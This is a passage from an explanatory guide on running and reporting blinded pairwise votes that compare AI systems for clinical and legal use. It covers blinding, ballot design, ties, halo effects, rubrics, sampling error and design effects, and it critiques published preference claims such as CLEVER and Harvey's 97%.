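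Salinas and colleagues went further because they had to hide which texts came from professors and which from machines. They standardised typography and formatting, and told the two AI systems to write about as much as the professors did, usually 50 to 108 words. They left in praise and encouragement, which people associate with chatbots, because the professors often used them too.

Editing the answers too much changes what the voters are judging. Displaying every heading in the same font is harmless, but deleting the headings from one system's answers removes something its users would see. A buyer comparing finished products should normally leave the wording and structure alone.

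### When an answer reveals its source

Voters may still recognise a system from its answers. A medical product might always open with a bold one-line summary, or list its references in a distinctive format. A general chatbot might always decline risky questions with the same phrase. Doctors who use one of the products daily are the most likely to notice, and they may also be the easiest to recruit.

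If voters recognise one system even occasionally, it can beat an equally good one. Suppose they recognise the medical product in 30% of pairs, choose it in 80% of those pairs, and split evenly on the rest. It will then win 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59% of decisive votes.

To check that voters were blind, testers usually show them some pairs again after their last vote and ask which system wrote which answer. Asking earlier could start them looking for clues. With two systems, voters who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time. Out of 200 independent guesses, a score between about 43% and 57% correct is consistent with chance. If voters get 70% right, they recognised the source in roughly 40% of pairs and guessed correctly in half of the remaining 60%.

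Voters can score highly even when the blinding has worked, because some will assume that the medical product wrote whichever answer they preferred. If that product wins 65% of votes on merit, those voters will guess correctly 65% of the time without recognising anything. Asking voters for their reasons helps to separate recognition from preference, since "the references looked familiar" suggests recognition and "it was more accurate" does not. A better check is to ask regular users of both products who have not voted which product wrote each answer.

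The tester should run this check on a small pilot, early enough to fix the problem. The tester can use software to convert all references to one format, and can replace stock refusals with a neutral sentence. If people can still identify the systems, the tester can at least report the selection rate separately for voters who use neither product.

### The same physicians, unblinded and then blinded

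Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had the same five physicians, from different departments of an Israeli teaching hospital, judge AI answers with and without knowing which system had produced them. In the first stage, the physicians knew which system was which, and each put five difficult clinical questions to GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and OpenEvidence. They could ask each system up to ten successive questions about a case, and then rated the result from 1 to 5 on eight aspects of quality and usefulness. This produced 75 sets of ratings.

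For the second stage, each physician submitted five new questions. Researchers put these to the same three systems and wrote one answer to each themselves. They gave all the answers a similar layout, length and style, and the physicians rated them without knowing the sources. The median rating for the AI answers was 4.0 in both stages, with no significant difference (p = 0.90).

This does not rule out an effect of names on physicians, because the questions, the people operating the systems and the answer format all changed along with the blinding. For instance, knowing the names might have raised the ratings in the first stage, while the researchers' greater practice with the systems raised them by the same amount in the second. By the study's own calculation, it could reliably detect a difference of about half a point, so it might well have missed a smaller one. It also collected ratings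 instead of votes, and a physician who gives two answers a 4 may still prefer one of them.

In the study, these five physicians were about as satisfied with answers someone else had obtained for them as with those they had obtained themselves. Their satisfaction was also a poor guide to the quality of the references. They were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence than with o1, although all of OpenEvidence's citations were real and about 65% of o1's were to sources that did not exist.

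To isolate the effect of names, a tester could show all voters the same answers but tell only a random half which system wrote each one. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, swapped the labels in one condition, presenting AI-written text as human and human-written text as AI. If swapping the labels changes the votes, the text cannot be the reason, because it is the same. A hospital could swap two product names in this way, provided it told the voters afterwards.

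### AI judges and expert voters

An answer can impress a reader by spelling out what a specialist takes for granted. In 2026, *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared two ways of having a language model analyse collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One used a single prompt, and the other used a series of prompts that told the model to identify hidden assumptions, look for gaps and challenge its own conclusions. AI judges preferred the structured version in 96.2% of direct comparisons. Of four blinded experts, two preferred the simple version, one preferred the structured version and one saw no meaningful difference.

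Four experts across three fields are too few to establish what specialists in any one field prefer, but their reasons are informative. The AI judges gave the structured version its highest marks for stating assumptions explicitly. The two experts who preferred the simple version thought those assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field, and valued concrete detail and factual discipline more.

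AI judges and people can favour the same system by very different margins. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), AI judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, while human readers preferred them 58.0% of the time.

Language models are cheap enough to vote on every pair, but they are uneven substitutes for professionals. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, GPT-4, when told to act as an expert, agreed with dietitians on 68% of overall choices and with psychologists on 64%, less often than the experts agreed with each other. Without that instruction, both figures were four points lower, while agreement with lay voters was 80%. Newer models can do better. Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority view of Philipp and colleagues' physicians almost as well as a typical physician did (kappa 0.69 against 0.71). But *Scaling Clinical Judgment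 to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models on five clinical tasks, and none agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with each other on all five. AI judges also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinicians' questions and then ranked all eight answers with the names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Revealing the names slightly reduced this preference, which suggests that it comes from the style or reasoning of the answers and that hiding names will not remove it. A tester who uses AI judges should therefore exclude the models being compared and their close relatives, and check a sample of the votes against those of professionals.

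## Designing the ballot

The choice of ballot can change which system wins, even if the voters and the answers stay the same. Suppose 100 clinicians each compare an answer from a medical product with one from a general-purpose model. Forty prefer the medical product's answer, 35 of them slightly and 5 strongly. Thirty prefer the general model's answer, 10 slightly and 20 strongly. Of the rest, 20 find the answers equally good and 10 would use neither. The table shows the result on four ballots, assuming that clinicians with no preference split evenly when they have to choose.

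| Ballot | Medical product | General-purpose model | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55 votes | 45 votes | not allowed |
| A, B or tie | 40 votes | 30 votes | 30 ties |
| A, B, tie or both bad | 40 votes | 30 votes | 20 ties, 10 both bad |
| Graded (slightly better = 1 point, much better = 2) | 45 points | 50 points | 30 votes worth no points |

The medical product wins on the first three ballots and loses on the fourth.

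### Forced choices, ties and "both bad"

A forced-choice ballot offers only A or B, which captures slight preferences that voters might otherwise record as ties. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how lawyers judge AI-written legal work, used a forced choice for this reason. Its instructions were to follow a slight preference even if the choice felt like a coin toss. The law professors in the study by Salinas and colleagues also faced a forced choice.

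But a forced choice hides how many voters had no real preference. In the example, 15 of the medical product's 55 votes came from clinicians who didn't prefer it. Undecided voters may also split unevenly. If 20 of the 30 picked the general model's answer because it looked more thorough, the result would be 50 to 50.

Allowing ties shows how often the choice of system makes no difference to the user, which helps a hospital decide whether to pay extra for a medical product. But voters can also choose a tie to avoid a difficult decision, and a tie doesn't necessarily mean the systems are equally capable. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of public Arena votes, in which 30–40% were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated very easy and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost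 no effect on the chance of a draw. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions of later votes 1–3% more accurate.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that closely matched pairs of models produce more ties (a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and its winning margin), which seems to contradict this. Both findings can be true, because a pattern can be clear in averages over hundreds of votes and still be of little help in predicting a single vote. The main lesson for testers is that a set of questions full of easy lookups will produce many ties, even if one system is much better on difficult cases. Reporting ties separately for easy and difficult questions would reveal this.

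A "both bad" option, like MedArena's "neither" button, separates joint failures from ordinary ties. A hospital might buy either system if 30 of 100 clinicians found the answers equally good, but not if those 30 found both unusable. The option changes each system's share of decisive votes only if voters who would have chosen the less bad answer now reject both. That can easily happen, and it loses information when one bad answer is vague and the other is dangerous. A tester can avoid this by making voters choose and then asking about each answer, "Would you use this?"

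### Strength of preference

In the example, the 20 clinicians who strongly preferred the general model may have noticed a dangerous dose in the medical product's answer. A simple vote gives their objection the same weight as a slight preference for one answer's wording. A graded scale, usually from "A is much better" to "B is much better", records how strong each preference is.

The headline figure then depends on how many points the tester gives each grade. With 1.5 points for "much better" instead of 2, the medical product would win 42.5 to 40. Voters may also disagree about what "much better" means. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that people are often unsure how to put a number on quality, even on a scale with only a few steps, and proposes instead asking how much they would pay.

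Grades can even make a ranking less accurate. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, reducing graded comparisons to simple wins makes the true order easier to recover. In their model, voters are as likely to say "much better" when two items are almost equal as when one is far ahead, and strong votes are no more likely than weak ones to favour the better item. The grades therefore add only noise. They found support for the result in film ratings, but the assumption would fail if clinicians reserved "much better" for answers that avoid a serious mistake.

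A tester can reasonably collect grades but use the simple selection rate as the headline figure. Grades contain information that simple votes lose, and the tester can still turn grades into simple votes afterwards. Strong votes against the winner are also a good place to look for errors.

### Two medical ballots

Two cardiology studies from 2026 show how the choice of ballot affects a published result, though neither compared two models. One compared an AI system's answers with cardiologists' answers, and the other compared cardiologists who had AI help with those who did not.

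Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026), in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, tested AmyloGPT, a version of GPT-4 that could consult Japan's 2020 guidelines on cardiac amyloidosis. In this disease, abnormal protein builds up in the heart. Ten physicians who were not specialists in the disease supplied 71 questions. AmyloGPT answered all of them, and five cardiologists divided them up and wrote one answer to each. The ten physicians and three other cardiologists then compared the answers without knowing their sources, and could not record a tie. The physicians chose AmyloGPT's answer 81.1% of the time, and the cardiologists chose it 83.6%.

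Forced guesses alone can't explain a margin this large, because voters with no preference would tend to pull the result towards 50% unless something like layout swayed them. But these figures don't show how often a voter thought the cardiologist's answer would have done just as well.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, one general cardiologist wrote an assessment with AMIE's help and another wrote one without it. A subspecialist then compared the two without knowing which was which, and could choose a tie if they were equivalent. The subspecialists preferred the AMIE-assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called 20.6% ties.

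AmyloGPT's headline figure is nearly twice AMIE's 46.7%, but AMIE's figure includes ties in the denominator. Excluding ties, the AMIE-assisted assessments won 59% of votes. If the subspecialists had been forced to choose, the figure could have been from 47% to 67%, depending on how they resolved the 22 ties. The remaining gap between the studies is hard to interpret because AmyloGPT was compared with cardiologists, whereas AMIE was used to assist them.

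Ballots with ties also make it easier to choose the wrong statistical test. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the overall preference was significant (p = 0.02), but their test treated the two percentages as if they came from separate groups of cases. Both came from the same 107 cases, and a vote for one side could not also go to the other. A standard two-sided test on the 85 decisive votes, which split 50 to 35, gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the lead could be due to chance.

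### Separate verdicts and the halo effect

An overall vote doesn't show why an answer won. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* warns that a single score hides the trade-offs people make, and that people looking for shortcuts are more likely to judge an answer by its superficial qualities than by facts that take effort to check. One remedy is to ask voters for separate verdicts on accuracy, completeness and clarity, as Feng and colleagues did with a ballot covering five dimensions.

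*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) used a long ballot, with nine responses for each pair of answers. Six people compared answers to programming questions on seven dimensions, including clarity, tone and mental effort, choosing A, B or tie on each. They then gave an overall preference and said how confident they were. The instructions told them to judge which answer better suited a described user, not which was correct. Preferences collected this way may be useful for choosing a writing style, but they are weak evidence of which system gives more accurate answers.

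Separate verdicts also produce several figures that could be reported as the main result. If a legal product wins 70% of votes on clarity and 45% on accuracy, its maker can advertise the 70%, or the 57.5% average, which makes the product look better than its rival overall. The tester should choose the main figure before the vote.

Even when a ballot asks about each quality separately, a voter's impression of one can influence their verdict on the others. Because of this halo effect, a clearly written answer may also receive high marks for accuracy. Kim (2020), writing about language tests, lists three sources: a general impression, one especially noticeable criterion, and difficulty telling the criteria apart, mainly because of insufficient training. Kim adds that halo effects can cancel out the extra work of developing several criteria.

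Experts also show halo effects. Dennis analysed marks that pairs of expert graders gave to undergraduate projects and found substantial halo effects, even though the graders marked the work as they read it. The effect was stronger between marks for the same section than between marks for different sections, so a general impression of the whole project cannot fully explain it. Supervisors who knew the student were no more prone to it than other graders.

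The three cardiologists who voted in the AmyloGPT study also rated every answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, consistency with guidelines, reasoning, completeness and absence of bias. AmyloGPT's answers had a median of 4 on all five, and the answers written by human cardiologists had a median of 3. It would be surprising if AmyloGPT had exactly the same advantage in accuracy as in absence of bias. AmyloGPT used lists in 84.5% of its answers and the human cardiologists in 4.2% of theirs, so a preference for organised answers could have raised all of AmyloGPT's ratings. But AmyloGPT may really have been better on every dimension, and medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show small differences between dimensions.

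Planted errors can also reveal halo effects, if different voters mark the original and the altered copy. If a copy with a wrong dose gets lower marks for clarity than the original, the error has influenced a judgment it should not affect. Similarly, a copy with the same facts but a poor layout can show whether presentation affects marks for accuracy.

### Error and harm flags

A flag is a yes-or-no question about one answer, such as "Does this contain a clinically significant error?" A preference vote can't provide this information, because the better of two answers may still be dangerous. Salinas and colleagues collected harm flags alongside the professors' votes.

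In the AMIE study, the flags were stronger evidence that AMIE helped than the overall vote of 50 to 35, and they suggest how it helped. Subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the AMIE-assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4% respectively. The flags also show that about one in eight assisted assessments still contained a significant error.

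Fujiki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically check for harmful or invented content. When they later asked AmyloGPT about two newer drugs that its guidelines did not cover, it named the wrong clinical trial for one and gave outdated approval information for the other. The votes do not show how many such errors the 71 answers contained, or whether voters noticed them.

Halo effects can also bias error flags. In the AMIE study, the subspecialist who compared two assessments also flagged their errors, so a subspecialist who already preferred one assessment may have looked harder for faults in the other. A hospital can reduce this risk by having one group of clinicians vote and another check each answer separately against guidelines or the patient's record.

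### Votes and rubrics in JudgmentBench

A rubric extends the idea of separate verdicts to a list of criteria that experts write for each task in advance. Graders award or deduct points for each criterion. Researchers at Stanford, Snorkel AI (a data company) and Harvey (which sells AI tools to law firms) built *JudgmentBench* to compare rubrics with pairwise votes. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and gave them 30 tasks from large-firm practice, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for jurors.

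For each task, a lawyer received three AI-written outputs, intended to be excellent, good and intermediate. Each lawyer alternated from task to task between comparing all three possible pairs, with no ties allowed, and scoring each output against a rubric. This produced 1,530 pairwise judgments and 1,539 rubric scores.

The researchers then combined the lawyers' judgments on each task and compared the resulting order with the intended one. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.908 for pairwise votes and 0.150 for rubrics. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per rubric score.

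Individual lawyers' votes favoured the output with the higher intended quality only 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores. The 0.908 reflects combined votes, which are much more reliable. Each pair of quality levels on each task received an average of 17 votes, and a majority of 17 independent voters who are each right 67% of the time will be right about 93% of the time.

#### How the researchers made the quality levels

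Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the outputs from the same instructions and documents. The researchers varied only a "quality profile", an instruction to perform at a single level (excellent, good or intermediate) on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 versions of each output, so two lawyers working on the same task usually read different texts.

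The researchers had two reasons to believe the levels differed in quality. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged that prompting produced differences like those found in junior lawyers' work. GPT-5.4 also chose excellent outputs over good ones in 69 of 100 comparisons, and good outputs over intermediate ones in 67 of 100. Other methods gave agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers chose a harder test so that the votes would not be trivial.

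#### Whether the votes tracked legal quality

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the output intended to be better was also longer, and excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A voter who always chose the longer text would have matched the intended order more closely than the lawyers did.

The researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again after replacing the weaker output with a new version longer than the excellent one. The excellent outputs' share of votes fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped the excellent outputs in the first round as much as it hurt them in the second, it accounted for 13.3 points of their original 20.3-point lead over 50%, and something else accounted for the other 7. The 95% interval for that remainder runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the lawyers may have been voting on very little besides length.

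This weakens the claim that the votes recovered a known order of quality, but it doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, so the lengthened versions may have been better as well as longer.

The rubric scores are a further reason for doubt. On about three-quarters of the criteria, a higher-quality output and a lower-quality one received the same number of points. The researchers suggest that rubrics may miss qualities such as persuasive force, which experienced lawyers recognise but find hard to define. They also acknowledge that these rubrics may have been a poor match for the differences in quality they had created between outputs. The outputs may also have been about equally good at what the rubrics' expert writers considered important. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, excellent outputs gained slightly more points than intermediate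 ones (10.3 against 9.4) but lost more in deductions (3.0 against 1.9), so their total was slightly lower.

Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice were the least likely to agree with the intended order, choosing the intended winner 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, but the result counts against treating the intended order as the true order of legal quality.

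*JudgmentBench* is therefore good evidence that lawyers can detect differences between texts more consistently by comparing them than by using these rubrics. It is much weaker evidence that those differences were in legal quality. A better test would include pairs of similar length in which one text contains a known legal error, and others in which each text has a different strength, since real drafts are often thorough but unclear, or clear but incomplete.

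Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics, and also explained the purpose of rubric items for part of the analysis. The study did not test a Harvey product, and the result reflects poorly on Harvey's rubrics, so commercial interest doesn't obviously explain it. Harvey's involvement does limit how widely the result applies, because the tasks reflect the work of large US firms and rubrics written by someone else might have done better.

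Voting saves the most time when a test has only two systems. One comparison takes about two minutes, while scoring both answers with a rubric would take about nine and a half. The advantage shrinks as more systems are added, because ten systems form 45 pairs but need only ten rubric scores per task. A developer can also see from a rubric which criteria an answer failed, so a tester might use votes for the main result and apply a rubric to a smaller sample.

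### Disagreement as information

Scoring votes against an intended order counts every vote for the other answer as a mistake. In *LegalBench2* (2026), Guha rejects this for much legal work, arguing that answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts can reasonably disagree about which is better. *LegalBench2* covers tasks from contract work to civil legal aid, and several attorneys compare the answers to each task.

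The project's website, LegalBench V2, gives the example of a contract clause that is technically correct but poorly suited to the client's tolerance for risk. One lawyer might prefer a cautious clause and another an aggressive one, and both could be right for their own clients. If ten lawyers split evenly for this reason, each system's selection rate is 50%, which looks the same as if nobody could tell the clauses apart.

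To distinguish the two, the tester needs many votes from each lawyer. A lawyer who chooses the cautious system in 18 of 20 pairs has a consistent preference, while ten lawyers who each split 10 to 10 probably have none. An average can hide large differences between voters. In the AmyloGPT study, one of the ten non-specialist physicians chose AmyloGPT's answers 31.0% of the time, and another chose them 97.2%. Both voted on the same 71 questions, so chance cannot explain a difference that large.

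Guha proposes a separate leaderboard for each attorney, which would let a law firm choose the system that best suits the partners who will use it. The project also aims to test whether AI graders can predict attorneys' preferences. A grader that learns only the majority view could be right most of the time but consistently wrong about a particular lawyer.

Lawyers sometimes prefer different briefs only because one of them missed an error, such as a wrong filing deadline. Flags for factual and legal errors help to separate these cases from real differences of opinion. Personal leaderboards also need many votes. After 20 decisive votes, the 95% margin of error on one lawyer's selection rate is about 22 percentage points either way, so only a strong preference would stand out.

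## Reporting one match-up: selection rates, ties and uncertainty

The way a tester treats ties can greatly change the headline result. Suppose clinicians cast 200 blind votes between a medical product and a general-purpose model. They choose the medical product 90 times and the general-purpose model 60 times, and call the other 50 pairs ties. Every figure in the table correctly describes those votes.

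| Measure for the medical product | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all votes | 90 / 200 | 45% |
| Share of decisive votes | 90 / (90 + 60) | 60% |
| Share with ties split evenly | (90 + 25) / 200 | 57.5% |
| Win difference | 45% − 30% | 15 points |
| How much more often clinicians chose it | 90 / 60 − 1 | 50% more often |
| Share of votes in which it won or tied | (90 + 50) / 200 | 70% |

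A reader who doesn't know about the ties could mistake the specialised model's 45% win rate for a defeat. Its 70% win-or-tie rate can make its lead look larger than it is, because the general model also won or tied in 55% of votes. Both companies could therefore advertise that their model won or tied in most votes.

"50% more often" is the most misleading of these, because readers may take it to mean that the product is 50% better or that half of all clinicians switched to it. "60% of clinicians preferred it" would also be wrong, because the 60% is a share of decisive votes, and a few clinicians may have cast most of them.

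Ties also affect the measures differently. If the clinicians had recorded 850 ties instead of 50, the medical product would still have 60% of decisive votes, and clinicians would still have chosen it 50% more often than the general model. But its share of all votes would be 9%, against 6% for the general model, and the win difference would be 3 points. A hospital deciding whether to pay extra for the product would want to know that clinicians had no preference in 85% of cases.

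For that reason, the win difference is usually a better headline figure than the decisive share, and Feng and colleagues use it in their clinical study. Splitting ties evenly gives the same information on another scale, since the result is always 50% plus half the win difference. If testers also publish the three counts (90, 60 and 50), readers can calculate whichever figures are not reported.

### How much of the lead could be chance

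Another 200 votes would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures how much a figure typically varies from one sample to the next. For a share p of n independent votes, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of the medical product's share of the 150 decisive votes is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 60%, from about 52% to 68%. If the tester repeated the whole vote many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

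The formula for the win difference has to include ties. If w is the share of all votes the product won and l the share it lost, then

SE = √((w + l − (w − l)²) / n).

In the example, this is √((0.45 + 0.30 − 0.15²) / 200) = 0.06, which gives an interval from about 3 to 27 points. The "50% more often" figure is very imprecise. Converting the interval for the decisive share into a ratio gives a plausible range of 9% to 111%.

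Both intervals exclude an even result, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the evidence is fragile, because if four of the product's 90 votes had gone to the general model instead, the interval for the decisive share would have included 50%.

A tester can avoid such a marginal result by working out the sample size beforehand. Suppose the product's true share of decisive votes is 55%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting that it is above 50%. This chance is the test's power. The observed share has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above 50% to count as significant. For it to get there 80% of the time, the true share has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. Near an even split, the standard error is about 0.5/√n, so

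0.05 = 2.8 × 0.5 / √n,

which gives √n = 28 and n = 784. The tester therefore needs roughly 780 independent decisive votes. Halving the lead to be detected quadruples the number.

| True share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed | All votes needed if a quarter are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 65% | 90 | 120 |

With 150 decisive votes, the tester in the example would have had only about a 70% chance of detecting a true share of 60%, so a non-significant result from a vote of this size is only weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

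The calculation also assumes that the tester analyses the votes once. A sponsor might instead check the result after every 150 decisive votes and stop as soon as its product is significantly ahead or behind. With five such checks, two equally good systems would produce a "significant" winner about 14% of the time instead of 5%. The tester should fix the number of votes in advance, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

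### Why repeated votes count for less

These formulas treat every vote as independent, but one clinician's votes tend to resemble each other. A clinician who likes short answers will keep choosing the system that writes them, so fifteen votes from that clinician provide less information about clinicians in general than one vote each from fifteen clinicians. Votes on the same question are also correlated, because they all depend on the same two answers.

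Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of votes in each group, such as one clinician's votes, and ρ is the correlation between votes in the same group. If ρ is 0, votes within a group are no more alike than votes from different groups. If it is 1, they are all identical. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the effective number of independent votes.

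Suppose ten clinicians each cast 15 of the 150 decisive votes, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, so the 150 votes are equivalent to about 62 independent ones. The interval around 60% widens to about 48% to 72%, and the lead is no longer significant.

Each additional vote from the same ten clinicians adds less information. With ρ at 0.1, their votes can never equal more than 10 / 0.1 = 100 independent votes, however many they cast. Reaching 780 would take at least 78 clinicians, or about 113 if each cast 20 decisive votes.

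The sixteen law professors in the study by Salinas and colleagues each judged roughly 150 to 200 pairs, for a total of 2,918. If ρ were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 10, and the votes would be worth about 290 independent ones. That is still plenty to show that the professors usually preferred the AI answers, since the margin of error around 75% would be about 5 points. It would be much less adequate if the selection rate were close to 50%.

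Google's *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), which compared AI models as tutors, had a similar problem with repeated judgments. In it, 206 educators and other teaching experts made 4,306 assessments of only 1,333 match-ups. Each match-up consisted of two tutoring conversations, and about three experts assessed it. If ρ within a match-up were 0.3, the assessments would be equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones. That figure doesn't account for each expert having made about 21 assessments. In Harvey's arena for legal AI, between three and ten lawyers review each pair, so the headline number of votes also overstates the evidence there.

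When each voter judges several questions and each question is judged by several voters, a single design effect is only an approximation. The tester can fit a hierarchical model to estimate the variation from voters and from questions separately. A simpler check is to recalculate the result many times from random samples of voters, keeping each voter's votes together, and then do the same with questions.

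### CLEVER

The medical-AI company John Snow Labs has used the ratio of votes as its headline figure. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with two of the company's medical models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. They report that doctors preferred the smaller medical model "45% to 92% more often" on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness.

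Doctors wrote 500 test cases for the study, so that no model could have seen them in training. The cases covered four tasks in about equal numbers: summarising a patient's records, answering questions about clinical notes, answering questions about research papers, and answering general medical questions without any source text. Other doctors reviewed the drafts until everyone agreed on them.

The voters were a professor of pathophysiology, a neurologist and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer. An earlier account by John Snow Labs also lists a dentist. The voters saw the answers in random order without the models' names, and voted separately on each of the three qualities. They could choose either answer, "neutral" or "none", with "none" meaning that neither answer was good enough.

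The table shows the results for which Kocaman and colleagues give both models' shares in the text. All are for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last three columns are recalculated from the rounded shares.

| Task and quality | Medical model | GPT-4o | Neutral or none | Medical model's share of decisive votes | Win difference | "More often" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, clinical relevance | 48% | 25% | 27% | 66% | 23 points | 92% |
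| Summaries, factuality | 47% | 25% | 28% | 65% | 22 points | 88% |
| Summaries, conciseness | 42% | 25% | 33% | 63% | 17 points | 68% |
| Questions on notes, factuality | 35% | 24% | 41% | 59% | 11 points | 46% |

So "45% to 92% more often" means the medical model won between 35% and 48% of all votes, or between 59% and 66% of decisive ones. Those are respectable leads, but doctors did not give the medical model a majority of all votes in any of these four comparisons.

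Other descriptions of the results use stronger wording. An earlier abstract of *CLEVER* states that John Snow Labs' small models "outperform GPT-4o by 45% to 92%", which presents a ratio of votes as a difference in quality. The company also advertised the model as "Preferred 88% more often" for summarising notes, which matches the selection rates of 47% and 25% for factuality.

The medical model did less well on the other tasks. For questions about research papers, it had a large lead in factuality, but votes on clinical relevance were often neutral. For general questions without source text, it led by 5 points in factuality but did not beat GPT-4o on clinical relevance. Kocaman and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's broader training.

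#### How certain the lead is

Kocaman and colleagues give no intervals for the vote shares. With about 125 cases per task and one vote per case, the 95% interval would be about 56% to 76% for the medical model's 66% on the relevance of summaries, and about 48% to 70% for its 59% on the factuality of answers about notes, so the second lead could be chance. Several votes per case would narrow the intervals somewhat, but three or four voters are a very small sample of doctors. If ρ for votes by the same doctor were 0.1, three doctors could not provide more information than 30 independent votes, however many votes they cast.

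The study also measured agreement between the doctors with the intraclass correlation, which can be read much like kappa. When they compared the small medical model with GPT-4o on factuality, the correlation for a single doctor was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the formula. The doctors agreed more on clinical relevance and most on conciseness.

Kocaman and colleagues interpret the positive values as a sign that the doctors were consistent in their relative judgments. That seems generous, since the 95% interval around even the highest value includes zero. The measure also treats votes as numbers on a scale from one model to the other, where "none" has no natural place.

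If doctors' votes on the same case are almost unrelated, a second vote on that case adds nearly as much information about average preference as a vote on a new case. But low agreement is worrying for factuality, which should depend more on the medical facts than on personal taste.

The doctors were much more consistent with themselves than with each other. When they judged the same questions again two weeks later, without access to their earlier votes, about 83% of their choices stayed the same. The intraclass correlations between the two rounds were 0.93, 0.65 and 0.60 for the three doctors. This suggests that each doctor had fairly stable standards but that they didn't share them, although some may have remembered the answers.

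#### Who the voters were

The article describes its voters inconsistently. In describing the test setup, it says they "are employees of our organization" and gives this as a reason for blinding them. Elsewhere it calls them external contractors who had worked with the company before but had not helped develop the models. Either way, the company selling the medical models paid the people who judged them. The article also says the same panel prepared the evaluation data.

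Blinding, shuffling and bias training reduce the risk that voters knowingly favoured their employer, but they don't remove the company's influence over the tasks or the qualities voted on. Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have won on conciseness because the company had trained them to be brief, and recommend fully independent evaluators in future.

John Snow Labs left conciseness out of a later test, against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saying that changes to the prompt affect it too easily. The company reported that doctors chose its model "four times more" often for factuality when extracting data from clinical texts. Doctors preferred its model in 21% of comparisons and Claude in 5%, with 74% ties, so the win difference was 16 percentage points. The test used a little over 200 prompts across four tasks. If about 50 of them concerned extraction and each received one vote,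 the four-to-one ratio would come from about ten votes against two or three.

CLEVER appeared in a journal in December 2025, but John Snow Labs had already presented the results in October 2024. The company now benchmarks newer medical models against GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the CLEVER votes are of little use to someone choosing between current products.

### Harvey's 97%

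A more famous claim concerns a custom version of GPT-4 that Harvey and OpenAI trained on US case law, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Harvey showed attorneys at ten of the largest law firms the custom model's answers beside GPT-4's answers to the same questions. According to OpenAI's *Harvey* (2024), the attorneys preferred the custom model's 97% of the time.

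OpenAI doesn't say how many votes were cast, whether attorneys could declare a tie, or whether they knew which model was which. Thirty-two wins out of 33 would round to 97%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a decisive win, so a small sample probably isn't the main problem.

It is harder to tell what the attorneys were rewarding. Winston Weinberg, one of Harvey's founders, said they usually preferred the custom model's answer because it was "longer, more complete" and covered more of the relevant case law. He also said that a cited case supported every sentence. An attorney could probably have recognised such an answer even with the names hidden. The vote is good evidence that these attorneys wanted thorough answers with citations, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from legal knowledge.

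OpenAI also reports "an 83% increase in factual responses", another relative figure without its starting point. An increase from 50% to 91.5% would fit, and so would one from 10% to 18.3%.

General-purpose models soon caught up with much of what legal AI companies had built. Harvey (2025) reported in *Expanding Harvey's Model Offerings* that seven models, when adapted for its software, beat the first Harvey system tested on BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks. Three of the seven came from companies other than OpenAI. Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google to its product and wrote that the best model depended on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, excelled at drafting but struggled with rules of evidence such as hearsay.

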